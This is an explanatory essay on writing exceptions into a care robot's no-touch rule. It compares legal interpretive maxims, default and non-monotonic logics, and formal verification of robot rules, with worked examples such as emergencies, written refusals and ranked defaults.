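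Software testers face a similar problem. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports studies of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. In the database, a single factor triggered 67 per cent of the failures, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98 per cent. None of the failures studied needed more than six factors. Testers can therefore check every small combination of factors instead of every combination of all the factors. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 960 ways to choose three and give each a value. Each test covers 120 of these, and 13 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all.

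A resident could plausibly judge 13 cases, but might not judge 1,024. Exceptions to exceptions also need only a few factors. The refusal matters in combination with an emergency, which makes two factors, and what the refusal covers is a third.

Those studies counted software faults, and nobody has shown that people's exceptions follow the same pattern. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the American standards institute where Kuhn works, cautions that even thorough combination testing can't guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues add that someone still has to specify the right result for each test. Most importantly, the method keeps the number of combinations manageable but combines only the factors that the makers supply. If nobody thinks of written refusals, none of the 13 cases will include one.

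### What people infer from an omission

The legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* means that to mention one thing in a list is to exclude others, and it applies to lists of exceptions too. One Florida Attorney General opinion concerned a law that covered all fireworks except certain listed kinds. Bottle rockets were not on the list, so the law covered them. Another opinion from the same office describes express exceptions as raising a "strong inference that no other exceptions were intended".

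Writing down some exceptions can make it harder to argue for the ones left out. When the resident said only "never touch a person", anyone could see that the rule was rough and that rescue might be an exception. Suppose the makers now define an emergency as choking, fire or cardiac arrest. A reader might reasonably conclude that they had considered falling shelves and chosen to leave them out, when they had forgotten them.

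Even judges disagree about when to draw this inference. *Esteras v. United States* (2025) concerned what a judge may consider before sending someone back to prison for breaking the conditions of supervised release. Congress had listed eight of the ten usual sentencing factors and left out retribution for the original crime. The government argued that judges had to consider the eight and were free to consider the others. Four federal appeals courts had allowed judges to consider retribution. The U.S. Supreme Court held, with two justices dissenting, that the list was complete and judges could not consider retribution.

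Ordinary readers may be less strict. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse found that people interpret rules with an "intuitive anti-literalism". In *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, Chen (2025) tested whether four legal maxims could change how more than 1,500 English speakers understood ambiguous text. *Expressio unius* was one of two that did. This shows that the maxim can influence people, but not that they apply it without prompting.

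The robot is stricter than any of these readers, because its formula permits contact only under the listed conditions. The resident might approve the list on the assumption that common sense will cover the rest, while the verifier treats everything else as forbidden. The makers can reduce this risk by telling the resident, "If it isn't on this list, the robot won't do it, even to save your life." This warning gives the resident a reason to look for gaps, but they may not find them all. The makers accept that risk in return for a robot that never touches people for reasons that aren't on the list.

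### Conditions the robot can detect

A clause is useful only if the robot can tell when it applies. Townsend and colleagues make this a requirement of their second stage, since a rule about emotions is useless to a robot that can't recognise them. The care robot's four conditions are brief, but the robot needs a good deal of equipment and information to detect each one.

| Condition | What the robot has to detect | How it could go wrong |
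|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A blocked airway, a falling object | The resident is only coughing |
| Request | Consent from the person it would touch | The resident was talking to someone on the phone |
| Care | An order, and that it came from a clinician | A visitor pretends to be a nurse |
| Refusal | A document and what it covers | The resident withdrew it last week |

Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless that person does not assent to the call. The exception respects the wishes of someone who has slipped and doesn't want a fuss, but it also covers an unconscious person, who can't assent. The robot must then not call for help when help is most urgent, and the person could die. Applying the exception only when the person is responsive fixes this. This adds one condition to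 the rule, but the robot also needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

Vague words cause a related difficulty. To decide whether a user is "undressed", Assadi and Inverardi let the user score types of clothing and set a threshold. In their example, the threshold is 0.8, a dress scores 1, trousers 0.5 and a T-shirt 0.4. A user in trousers and a T-shirt scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while a user in one sock and a hat scores 0.23 and does not. Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, although climbing the stairs can also raise the heart rate. The numbers make the clause usable, but they also turn an ethical choice into a setting that the resident might never see.

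Any robot that makes exceptions has to recognise when they apply, whether or not they come from a written list. Writing the clauses out exposes this problem while the makers can still fix it by adding a sensor, removing the clause or removing the capability that made it necessary. Calinescu and colleagues accept that sometimes no workable combination exists, and consider cancelling the robot a proper outcome when that happens.

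### Clauses that cover everything else

Makers who worry about omissions may want to finish the list with "or unless contact is necessary". The formula becomes

□(touch → emergency ∨ request ∨ care ∨ necessary)

This covers the falling shelf and anything else nobody thought of. But someone or something now has to judge what counts as "necessary" in every difficult case. A verifier can check that the robot touches people only when "necessary" is true, yet a robot that always set it to true would pass. If the makers define the word as "whenever the resident would agree", they are again relying on the judgement that the list was meant to replace.

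Lawyers narrow such phrases with the maxim *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which general words after a list cover only things like those in the list. Chen cites a Roman will that left someone certain wines "and all sweet things". The jurist Labeo took the last phrase to include only drinks. This was the other maxim that changed how people read the text in Chen's experiment. By the same reasoning, "choking, fire, cardiac arrest or a similar threat to life" would cover the shelf but not a wish to comfort someone who is crying. This clause is much better than "unless necessary", though the robot must still judge which threats are similar.

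The makers can also attach the catch-all to a different action. When the robot detects distress and no clause permits contact, it can call a person:

□(distress ∧ ¬(emergency ∨ request ∨ care) → ◇call)

The makers would set a deadline here too. The condition for calling an operator can be much looser than the conditions for touching a resident, because an unnecessary call wastes a few minutes of the operator's time, while unnecessary contact can break a bone. The operator supplies the judgement the list lacks. This works when a resident is crying or confused, but a shelf falls in less than a second. The makers need a written clause for any danger that arrives before a person can answer.

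## How do default and non-monotonic logics handle exceptions?

In a monotonic logic, adding a formula never removes an earlier conclusion. The makers therefore had to rewrite a formula they had already checked so that the robot could roll an unconscious resident onto one side despite the written refusal. Some non-monotonic logics, where new formulas can remove old conclusions, would let them write "touching is normally forbidden" and add each exception as a separate rule without changing the first.

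### Conclusions that a new premise can remove

Let Σ be a set of premises, φ a conclusion, and ⊢ the relation "supports the conclusion". A logic is monotonic if, for any further premises Σ′,

if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ

where ∪ joins two sets. A logic is non-monotonic if this sometimes fails. The price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains, is that true premises no longer guarantee a true conclusion. They make it plausible, likely or typical.

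The simplest example of non-monotonic reasoning is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not known or derivable as false. A passenger who sees no 3 a.m. bus on the timetable concludes that there isn't one, and drops that conclusion if one is added. Brachman and Levesque (2005) show in *Defaults* that this reasoning is non-monotonic. From p alone, one concludes ¬q because nothing supports q, but that conclusion no longer follows once q is added.

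The closed-world assumption only fills in missing facts. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz point out in *Know your exceptions* that the assumption cannot represent a rule that holds normally but not always, which is what the resident's rule seems to be.

### Reiter's default logic

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) treats conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn. The paper appeared the next year in a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence* that also presented two other non-monotonic systems. According to Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, researchers regard that issue as the main catalyst for the field.

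A default has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If the prerequisite is known, and it is consistent to assume the justification, then draw the conclusion. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, illustrates this with a rule for German football organisers, that a match takes place unless there is snow in the stadium:

football : ¬snow / match takes place

If the organisers wrote the rule in ordinary logic as "football ∧ ¬snow → match takes place", they would have to establish that there will be no snow before concluding that the match takes place, so they could not schedule one in winter. The default lets them assume there will be no snow until they hear otherwise. Someone has to establish the prerequisite, but the justification stands until someone shows that it is false. Duarte d'Almeida used this difference in the burden of proof to tell exceptions from other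 conditions.

For the care robot, let E mean that there is an emergency, F that touching is forbidden and P that touching is permitted. F and P concern one particular contact that the robot is considering, and they exclude each other. The makers write two defaults:

- ban: true : F / F
- rescue: E : P / P

The word "true" means that the ban needs no prerequisite. In words, touching is normally forbidden, and in an emergency it is normally permitted.

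To draw conclusions, the robot starts from the known facts and applies any default whose prerequisite it has established and whose justification is consistent with everything it has concluded so far. It adds the default's conclusion and repeats this until no more defaults apply. If a later conclusion contradicts a justification it relied on earlier, the attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds, the final set of conclusions is called an extension.

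When the robot knows nothing about the situation, only the ban can apply, so there is one extension and it contains F. Now suppose the robot learns of an emergency. If it applies the ban first, it adds F, which rules out P and blocks the rescue default. If it applies the rescue default first, it adds P, which blocks the ban. So there are two extensions, one with F and one with P, and nothing so far favours either.

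The rescue default can't remove the ban in an emergency, although the makers might have expected it to. Both defaults are normal, that is, each one's justification is the same as its conclusion. Reiter proved that a set of normal defaults always has at least one extension. Antoniou explains that such sets are also semi-monotonic, which means that every earlier extension remains when a default is added, perhaps with more conclusions in it. The extension with F therefore remains after the rescue default is added.

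The robot's next action depends on how it treats the two extensions. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what both contain, which here is "F or P" but neither F nor P alone. A credulous reasoner accepts anything that at least one contains, so it finds F and P each acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that credulous reasoning is useful for setting out the options before somebody chooses, but a robot beside a choking resident has no time to set out options and wait for a choice.

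Sceptical reasoning can let a detail of the arm's programming settle a question that the rules left open. When neither P nor F follows, the robot stands still if its makers programmed the arm to move only when P follows, but reaches out if they programmed it to stop only when F follows.

Some conclusions still follow despite the conflict. Suppose the robot phones for help if touching is forbidden in an emergency, and also phones if it is about to attempt a rescue. Both extensions then contain the phone call. Logicians call this a floating conclusion, because the arguments for it contradict each other. The philosopher John Horty considers such conclusions acceptable when they are valuable and mistakes have minor consequences. Here, a mistake would mean only an unnecessary phone call.

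### Two ways to make the rescue win

One cure is to build "no emergency" into the justification of the ban:

true : F ∧ ¬E / F

When the robot knows nothing, it can still assume F and ¬E together, so it concludes F. When it knows E, it can't assume ¬E, so the ban is blocked and the only extension contains P. Antoniou uses the same repair for Bill, a high school dropout. Dropouts are typically adults and adults typically have jobs, but nobody should conclude from this that Bill has one. Antoniou therefore adds not being a dropout to the justification of the second default.

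The robot's makers have to keep ¬E out of the prerequisite, or the ban would stop applying whenever the robot was unsure whether there was an emergency.

The other solution keeps both defaults unchanged and ranks the rescue above the ban. In the prioritised default logic that Gerhard Brewka published in 1994, the robot always applies the highest-ranked applicable default. In a known emergency, it therefore applies the rescue first and adds P, which blocks the ban. When there is no known emergency, the rescue's prerequisite is not met, so the ban applies as before.

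As a third repair, the makers could turn the exception into a strict rule, E → P. P would then be certain in an emergency, and the ban could never apply. Antoniou uses this method to represent a rule of German law under which a foreigner who commits a crime is normally expelled, but political refugees are strictly exempt. The method works well unless the exception itself needs an exception.

The written refusal of treatment, R, is one. With E → P in place, a default that forbids touching in an emergency after a refusal would never apply, because P would already be certain. A strict rule to the same effect would be worse, since E and R together would then make the facts contradictory. With ranked defaults, the makers only have to add

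refusal: E ∧ R : F / F

and rank it highest. If they later decide that the refusal doesn't cover rolling the resident onto one side, S, they can add a fourth default above it:

recovery position: E ∧ R ∧ S : P / P

| What the robot knows | Defaults that could apply | Extensions without ranking | Result with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ban | F | F |
| R | Ban | F | F |
| E | Ban, rescue | One with F, one with P | P |
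| E and R | Ban, rescue, refusal | One with F, one with P | F |
| E, R and S | All four | One with F, one with P | P |

The makers had to rewrite their monotonic formula to handle the case in the last row. With ranked defaults, they get the right answer by adding one rule and ranking it. They could handle requests the same way, by giving the top rank to a default that permits requested contact. The resident could then ask for a hand out of the chair even with the refusal still on file.

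If the makers used justifications instead, they would have to edit an old rule each time they added a new one. They would add ¬R to the justification of the rescue default to allow for the refusal, and ¬S to the justification of the refusal to allow for the recovery position. But each edit would change only the rule that the new rule defeats, so the ban would not change again.

### One broken arm

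Combining assumptions that are each reasonable may be dangerous. Antoniou discusses an example by David Poole in which a robot's arm is usable by default unless it is broken. The robot knows that one of its two arms is broken but not which one. Nothing shows that the left arm in particular is broken, so the robot concludes that it is usable, and it concludes the same about the right arm. Reiter's logic therefore gives a single extension, in which both arms are usable. A care robot that reasoned this way might use its broken arm to help lift the resident.

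Torsten Schaub's 1992 variant, constrained default logic, requires all the assumptions behind an extension to be consistent with each other. It gives two extensions here, each with a different usable arm, so a sceptical robot would rely on neither arm.

This stricter requirement isn't always better. Someone packing for a trip may take a sweater because the weather may be bad and a swimsuit because it may be good. Those assumptions conflict, but packing both is sensible. Antoniou thinks that no version of default logic is the correct one and that the choice depends on the problem. The makers of a robot that lifts people should choose a version that doesn't allow assumptions that conflict with a known fault.

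### The same rules in other logics

**Negation as failure.** In the programming language Prolog, "not refused" succeeds when the program tries to derive "refused" and fails. This is the closed-world assumption applied inside a rule. Answer set programming, which grew out of work by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz in the 1980s, gives such programs a precise meaning. The makers could write

permitted ← emergency, not refused
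forbidden ← not permitted

where the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". An answer set is a set of conclusions that the rules support under exactly the assumptions about missing facts that the set itself bears out. With no emergency, the program can't derive "permitted", so "forbidden" follows. With an emergency, "permitted" follows, and with an emergency and a refusal, "forbidden" follows again. To allow the recovery position, the makers add "permitted ← emergency, recovery position" and change nothing else. If two rules each depend on the other's failure, there can be two answer sets, much like two extensions.

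Answer set programs can also contain ordinary negation, so that "¬refused" means that the robot has positive evidence that there is no refusal. Choosing between this and default negation is a safety decision. If a robot needed positive evidence before helping a choking visitor who has no file in its records, it would let the visitor die. For an injection that can wait until tomorrow, the makers should require positive evidence, because a missing refusal document may only mean that nobody scanned it.

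**Circumscription.** John McCarthy's idea, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to presume that a situation is "as unencumbered with abnormalities and oddities" as one's knowledge allows. The makers write ordinary formulas with extra terms for abnormality:

¬ab₁ → F
E ∧ ¬ab₂ → P

The first formula means that touching is forbidden unless the case is abnormal in the first way. The robot then considers only the situations with as little abnormality as possible. In an emergency, ab₁ or ab₂ has to be true, since otherwise the contact would be both forbidden and permitted. The robot can't tell which, so it is as stuck as it was with two unranked defaults. The makers can settle this without changing the old formulas. They add E → ab₁, which declares every emergency abnormal for the purposes of the ban. For the refusal, they add E ∧ R → ab₂ and a third rule, E ∧ R ∧ ¬ab₃ →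 F.

Sacco and colleagues note that circumscription marks exceptions explicitly, whereas default logic leaves them implicit in whatever blocks a rule. With explicit marking, someone investigating an incident could look up which abnormality the robot had accepted.

But when nothing is known, circumscription leads the robot to conclude that there is no emergency (¬E) as well as F, while default logic gives only F. This is because the least abnormal situation has no abnormality, and the two formulas can hold in it only if there is no emergency. A robot that had concluded ¬E might stop looking for an emergency. The makers could prevent the robot from adjusting E to reduce abnormality, but then F would no longer follow when the robot didn't know whether there was an emergency.

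**Defeasible logic.** Donald Nute developed this logic in the 1980s, and Guido Governatori and others have since applied it to legal rules. It has strict rules, defeasible rules and a superiority relation that says which rule beats which. The makers would treat P as the denial of F and write three defeasible rules:

⇒ F
E ⇒ P
E, R ⇒ F

The makers would declare each rule superior to the one above it. A rule applies if all its conditions hold. P follows if some rule for P applies and every rule for F either has a condition that fails or is inferior to a rule for P that applies. In an emergency without a refusal, the third rule's conditions fail and the first rule is inferior to the second, so P follows. There are no extensions to choose between. If the makers forget to say which rule is superior, neither F nor P follows.

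Defeasible logic also has rules that can only block a conclusion. It calls them defeaters, though elsewhere a defeater is a fact. One such rule could block F when the resident is coughing hard, without establishing P. The robot would then have neither a ban nor a permission, and its makers could tell it to move closer and ask whether the resident can breathe.

**Rational closure.** In 1990, Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor asked which general principles any sensible reasoning about "normally" should satisfy. One is cautious monotony: if premises support two conclusions, adding one conclusion to the premises should not remove the other.

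Reiter's logic violates this principle. An example from David Makinson, which Antoniou repeats, has two defaults, "normally a" and "if a or b, normally not a". At first only the first default can apply. It gives a, and "a or b" follows from that. But if someone stores "a or b" as a fact, the second default can apply too, which creates a new extension containing "not a". So a robot that saved its own conclusions as facts could later reach different ones without learning anything new. Antoniou recommends storing such a conclusion as a default that records the assumptions behind it.

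Rational monotony is stronger. It requires a conclusion to still hold when a premise is added, unless the earlier premises gave reason to doubt the new one. If touching is normally permitted in an emergency, it should still be permitted in an emergency with the television on, unless the television is normally off in emergencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this principle more controversial and mentions a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker.

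Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure satisfies both principles and computes a ranking from the rules. It first tests each rule's condition against all the rules together. E would make the contact both forbidden and permitted, so emergencies are exceptional. The ban goes in the lowest rank and the other two rules move up. It then repeats the test with those two. "E and R" still produces a contradiction, so the refusal moves up again. The final order, from lowest to highest, is ban, rescue, refusal, the same order the makers would have chosen by hand.

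The drawback is that an exceptional case loses every rule in the ranks below it, including rules unrelated to the exception. Suppose the makers add "normally, do not film the resident", which goes in the lowest rank with the ban. In an emergency, rational closure drops both rules, so the robot no longer has a reason not to film. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Their usual example is a penguin, which is an unusual bird because it can't fly but presumably still has wings.

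| Logic | The ban | What makes P follow in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Default logic | true : F / F | ¬E in the ban's justification, or a higher rank for the rescue |
| Answer set programming | forbidden ← not permitted | A rule that derives "permitted" |
| Circumscription | ¬ab₁ → F | A formula that makes emergencies abnormal |
| Defeasible logic | ⇒ F | A superior rule for P |
| Rational closure | Normally F | The rescue rule, with a computed rank |

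### Which rule wins?

Rational closure relies on specificity, the principle that a rule about a narrower class of cases overrides a rule about a wider one. Every emergency with a refusal is an emergency, so the refusal rule overrides the rescue rule. The makers don't have to rank their rules, but the result depends on how they word them. If they had written "if R, normally F" instead of "if E and R, normally F", neither the rescue rule nor the refusal rule would be narrower. Rational closure would then put the refusal rule in the lowest rank with the ban, because a refusal alone contradicts none of the rules. In an emergency it would drop both rules, and the robot would be permitted to touch someone who had refused treatment.

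In many conflicts, neither rule is a special case of the other, so somebody has to rank them. For example, when a nurse asks the robot to hold a protesting patient, one rule may permit contact that a clinician has ordered and another may forbid contact that the patient is resisting. Antoniou makes the same point about law, where a more recent statute overrides an older one even if it is no more specific. Makers who have no view on which of two rules should take priority can leave them unranked, but then they need to decide what the robot does when both apply, such as stopping and calling an operator.

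Even a complete ranking can be ambiguous. Suppose the resident has a fever and the robot has three instructions, from lowest to highest rank:

- from the resident's daughter: if there is a fever, give the tablets
- from the nurse: if there is a fever, do not sit the resident up
- from the doctor: if the resident takes tablets, sit the resident up

The doctor's instruction ranks highest, but it applies only once the resident has taken tablets. A robot that always applies the highest-ranked instruction available therefore starts with the nurse's, then follows the daughter's and gives the tablets. The doctor's instruction now applies, but the nurse's has already blocked it, so the resident swallows the tablets lying flat, against the doctor's wishes.

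The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over rules like these. Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject the step-by-step method and think the robot should give the tablets and sit the resident up. James Delgrande and Schaub consider the rules incoherent. Horty argued in 2007 that the rules make sense as conditional commands, and he agrees with Brewka and Eiter about the result. A cautious carer might withhold the tablets and ring the daughter, which disobeys only the lowest-ranked instruction. The makers should work through such chains themselves, because logics differ in how they handle the same ranking.

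Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) connects these rankings to the philosophical debate about what force, if any, a defeated rule still has. When a default's prerequisite holds, that prerequisite is a reason for the conclusion, and the ranking orders these reasons by strength. Horty also allows defaults about other defaults, which can change the ranking or remove a rule from consideration. His theory can therefore distinguish the falling shelf, which outweighs the ban, from the request for help, which can remove the ban from consideration.

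But a ranking is cruder than the weighing Ross described. It records which of two reasons is stronger but not by how much, and two weaker reasons can't combine to beat a stronger one. If the makers rank "push people clear of falling objects" above the ban, the robot will push a visitor out of the way even when the falling object is an empty cardboard box. To prevent that, they have to write the object's weight into the rule.

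### Obligations and permissions that hold by default

The robot has to draw conclusions about facts, such as whether the resident is choking, and about what it may do. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) combines the two in one system. ("Deontic" means concerned with obligation and permission.) Defaults about facts supply the conditions for norms, which have defaults of their own. For example, if Mary is an adult, she normally has a job, and if she has a job, she must file a tax form. If she turns out to be a student, the system no longer assumes that she has a job or concludes that she must file. Similarly, if a resident is clutching their throat and can't speak, the robot could conclude that their airway is probably blocked, and therefore that it may help.

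Each step of a proof in this system has two lists, one of things that must follow from the premises and one of things that must not. Exceptions go on the second list. In one example, a person must not eat with their fingers at a meal unless the meal is asparagus. If asparagus is served, the proof that eating with fingers is forbidden is no longer valid.

Piazza and Sabatini handle specificity by comparing obligations in pairs and writing the condition of the narrower one into the wider one as an exception. This is the first of the two fixes for the robot's defaults, and it requires changing the older rule. They leave rankings to future work, partly because ranked systems aren't semi-monotonic, so a new rule can destroy an old extension. But the robot's makers would want a ranking so that a new rule can do this.

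Their system also distinguishes lifting a ban from granting permission. When an exception applies, the obligation not to act lapses, but deriving that the act is permitted requires a further rule. The makers would have to decide whether the robot needs a positive permission before it touches anyone, and a robot with strong arms should need one.

Rules with exceptions in their justifications can also leave Reiter's logic with no extension. Piazza and Sabatini give an example with three defaults. In a household version, a robot might answer the door unless it is answering the phone, answer the phone unless it is seeing to the kettle, and see to the kettle unless it is answering the door. Whichever task it starts with, another default still applies and undermines the first, so every attempt to build an extension fails. Piazza and Sabatini therefore use Witold Łukaszewicz's 1988 modified definition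 of an extension, which rules out any step that would undermine an earlier one. This gives three extensions, in each of which the robot does one task.

They argue that an agent reasoning about norms has to be credulous, because a sceptical one would discard too many obligations that might hold. Credulous reasoning may suit a person working out which duties might apply, but it would be reckless for deciding whether the arm may make contact. The arm would move if a single extension contained P, even if every other extension contained F. The evidence for the system is mathematical proofs and 15 worked examples, which show that it can express such rules but not that people can write them correctly.

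### Who supplies the exceptions?

Sacco and colleagues say that a non-monotonic logic still needs some way of identifying the exceptions to a rule. Otherwise the rule that carnivores eat meat means only that carnivores eat meat except those that don't. People sometimes recommend these logics because nobody can list every exception, and Sacco and colleagues agree that listing usually fails, since one can rarely be sure that the list is complete. "Prime numbers are odd" is a rare case where listing works, because 2 is the only exception.

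Suppose the care robot's makers write only the ban, and the robot then learns that the resident is choking. Nothing in its rules connects choking with permission to touch, so the new fact contradicts nothing and F still follows in all five logics in the table. The robot stands back, just as it did under □¬touch(robot, person).

An "abnormal" term doesn't help by itself, because the robot treats a case as abnormal only if another formula requires it to. Someone has to think of an exception, such as choking, before they can write that formula.

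Defaults make it easy to add exceptions later, but this advantage is limited because Troquard and colleagues' translation of "unless" offers much the same in classical logic. Classical logic can't reach a verdict when facts are missing, though. If the robot has no information about whether anyone has refused treatment, the translated rule may give no answer unless the makers add an assumption. A default has that assumption built in, and it also shows which verdict the robot will favor when information is missing.

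The makers also have to interpret conflicts that arise while the robot is in use. Sacco and colleagues distinguish exceptions, where both the rule and the information about the case are sound, from counterexamples, which show that the rule is wrong, and errors, where the information about the case is faulty. If the robot's log shows that the resident complained when it would not touch them, the resident may have needed help getting up, which would be an exception. They may never have minded being touched, which would be a counterexample to a rule the makers had misunderstood from the start. Or the microphone may have picked up the television, which would be an error. The makers could add a new default to the logic in all three cases, but should do so only for an exception.

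## What can a verifier prove about a rule with exceptions?

The makers want to promise the resident that the robot will touch people only when its rules allow it. That promise should hold whatever the robot learns next, but a defeasible conclusion may not. For example, "touching is forbidden here" follows on a quiet afternoon but no longer follows when the resident chokes. It may therefore seem impossible to prove anything lasting about a robot that reasons this way.

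The usual solution is to prove that the robot always obeys a fixed set of rules, given what it knows at the time, instead of proving something about any one contact. This property doesn't change, even though whether a particular touch is forbidden can change from minute to minute.

### Freezing the rules and compiling them

Suppose the makers stop adding rules for a while and call the current set version 1. It contains the ban, the rescue default, the written refusal and the recovery position, ranked in that order from lowest to highest. Only three facts matter, namely an emergency (E), a refusal (R) and a contact that only rolls the person onto one side (S). They can combine in eight ways, and the ranked defaults permit contact in three of them. The makers can write the result as an ordinary formula:

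□(touch → known(E) ∧ (¬known(R) ∨ known(S)))

Here "known(E)" means that the robot has recorded an emergency, and "¬known(R)" means that it has no record of a refusal. Each is either true or false at any moment, so the rule doesn't need a default for missing information.

A verifier can check this formula just as it checked the flat ban. If the robot passes, then in every behaviour the world model allows, it touches people only when version 1 permits this given what the robot knows. Learning that someone is choking doesn't undermine the proof, because the verifier covered the robot's states both before and after it learns this.

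Chitta Baral and Jicheng Zhao took a similar route in 2007 with a non-monotonic temporal logic called N-LTL. They considered an agent whose goal is to always keep some condition true, and whose owner later accepts that the condition may fail in certain circumstances. The owner adds the exception separately, and a translation turns the goal and the exception together into an ordinary temporal formula.

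Compiling a rule can change what it does when facts are missing. Troquard and colleagues give their curtain rule both as a classical formula and as an answer set program. Suppose the user asks for open curtains and the robot knows nothing about the user's clothes or mood. The classical formula yields no obligation. The answer set program counts missing facts as false, so it treats the user as undressed and calm, and the robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why. If a maker verifies one version and installs the other, the proof doesn't apply to the robot it delivers.

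### What verification found in two designs

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built tools that check a robot's design against SLEEC rules. The tools translate each rule, with its unless-clauses and deadlines, into tock-CSP, a notation for systems that interact over time. A program called a model checker then searches the design's possible behaviours for one that breaks the rule. Five experts in fields including law, ethics and psychology wrote rules for a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people get dressed.

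The drone's design broke one of the two rules that applied to it. Under that rule, when its battery is critical, the drone should fly home unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a limit, in which case it should sound an alarm. The design sent the drone home without checking for a person. Verification can catch mistakes like this one, where the experts had written down the exception but the software didn't implement it.

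The dressing robot broke one of five rules. If it abandoned an attempt to dress the user, it had to give the user two minutes to agree to another try before a call to support could connect. An engineer had separately required every support call to connect within one minute. The model checker found a sequence in which the user falls, the robot starts a call, and then it abandons the dressing. The call must connect within one minute, but the dressing rule blocks it for two. A domain expert considered the one-minute deadline too strict, so the remedy was to relax it. That seems a poor choice for someone who has just fallen, and letting a fall override the two-minute wait might have been better. The model checker could find the conflict, but people had to decide which requirement to change.

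These checks covered models of the control software, not physical robots. The rule language also assumes that answers to queries such as "is the user distressed?" are "always immediately available", but a real robot may get a wrong answer or none.

The care robot's proof covers combinations of events that no tester would have thought of, but it has similar limits. It holds only if the world model is accurate and the installed software matches the design. As with the flat ban, it can't reveal a missing exception. Version 1 has no clause for requests, so a robot that leaves the resident on the floor after being asked for help would pass.

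### Verifying again after a change

The makers now add requests (Q) to produce version 2:

□(touch → known(Q) ∨ (known(E) ∧ (¬known(R) ∨ known(S))))

If the makers don't change the robot's software, the old proof still holds, because a robot that touches people only in the cases version 1 permits also complies with version 2, which permits more. But the robot won't use the new exception to help anyone out of a chair until the makers change the software and verify it again. A new restriction, such as a ban on abdominal thrusts for a resident with fragile ribs, requires a new proof even if the software stays the same.

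A change to one rule can also make it conflict with another. Calinescu and colleagues' home-care robot was not allowed to call emergency support for four minutes if someone on the floor did not assent, but it had to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounded soon after a fall, the robot could not obey both rules. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

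The makers therefore need to recheck more than the rule they changed, though not always the whole set. Two rules that share no events or measurements can't conflict, so Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool skips such pairs. Their 21 rules for the dressing robot form 210 pairs, of which only 49 needed checking. The checks for conflict and redundancy took less than 40 minutes in total. Longer deadlines made the checks much slower. When the researchers multiplied every deadline by eight, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

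Some changes can't wait for a new proof. If the resident decides on Monday to stop accepting help with standing up, the robot should comply on Monday. The makers can prepare for likely changes like this one by writing them into the rules as conditions, such as "the resident has withdrawn permission". The robot then only has to record the withdrawal as a fact, and the existing proof covers what it does next. If the makers did not foresee a change, they can keep the robot on the old version of the rules until the new one is verified, and suspend the affected task if the old version is no longer acceptable.

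A robot that learns in use is harder to verify, because its behaviour can change without anyone issuing a new version. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that developers can't fully verify such systems in advance. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to new norms while keeping formal guarantees as an open challenge.

### Lists and defaults compared

People can freeze and compile either a written list of exceptions or a set of ranked defaults. The two differ mainly in how people maintain them and what happens before compilation.

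| | Written list | Ranked defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Easy while the list is short; people can misread nested clauses | Each rule is short, but readers need the ranking to know which one wins |
| Adding an exception | Edit the formula, or extend the chain of clauses and recompile | Add a rule and rank it |
| Missing information | May give no verdict unless the makers add an assumption | Gives a verdict based on a built-in assumption |
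| Computing cost at worst | High: deriving an obligation is coNP-complete | Higher for Reiter's logic; low for defeasible logic |
| Guarantee | Proof for one version of the rules | The same proof once the makers freeze and compile the rules; before that, conclusions that new facts can remove |

To test whether a conclusion follows in classical logic, a program may have to search through a huge number of combinations of facts. Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that reasoning in Reiter's default logic is harder still, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. The program has to search through combinations of defaults and, for each one, run classical searches to check what follows and whether the assumptions are consistent. Even if those classical searches were instant, the program would still have to search through the combinations of defaults.

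Propositional defeasible logic takes far less computation. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that it runs in linear time, so doubling the size of the rule set roughly doubles the time needed. The version with obligations and permissions also runs in linear time, as Neufeld (2022) notes in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. Part of the reason is that this logic handles only single facts and their negations, so it can't represent the information that one of the robot's two arms is broken without saying which.

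For a household robot's short rule set, verification takes most of the computation, and the amount depends more on the number of possible states than on the choice of logic. The makers could reasonably maintain the rules as ranked defaults, give the verifier the compiled formula and give the resident a plain list of exceptions, as long as they generate all three from the same version.

### Asking before touching

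Defeasible logic can have trouble with the order of actions. In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo tested a program on the case of Mrs A., an 88-year-old woman who refuses an examination. She is severely anaemic and may be bleeding from the stomach, which could kill her.

Before the patient refuses, the program recommends that the doctor obtain her consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. Its recommendations don't change after she refuses, because one of its rules treats anaemia as casting doubt on her capacity to decide. If she has also refused in a living will, the program recommends nothing, because another rule assumes that anyone with a living will is in their right mind. But a living will is evidence about the person's state of mind when they signed it, so this rule could wrongly give full weight to something a confused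 patient says today.

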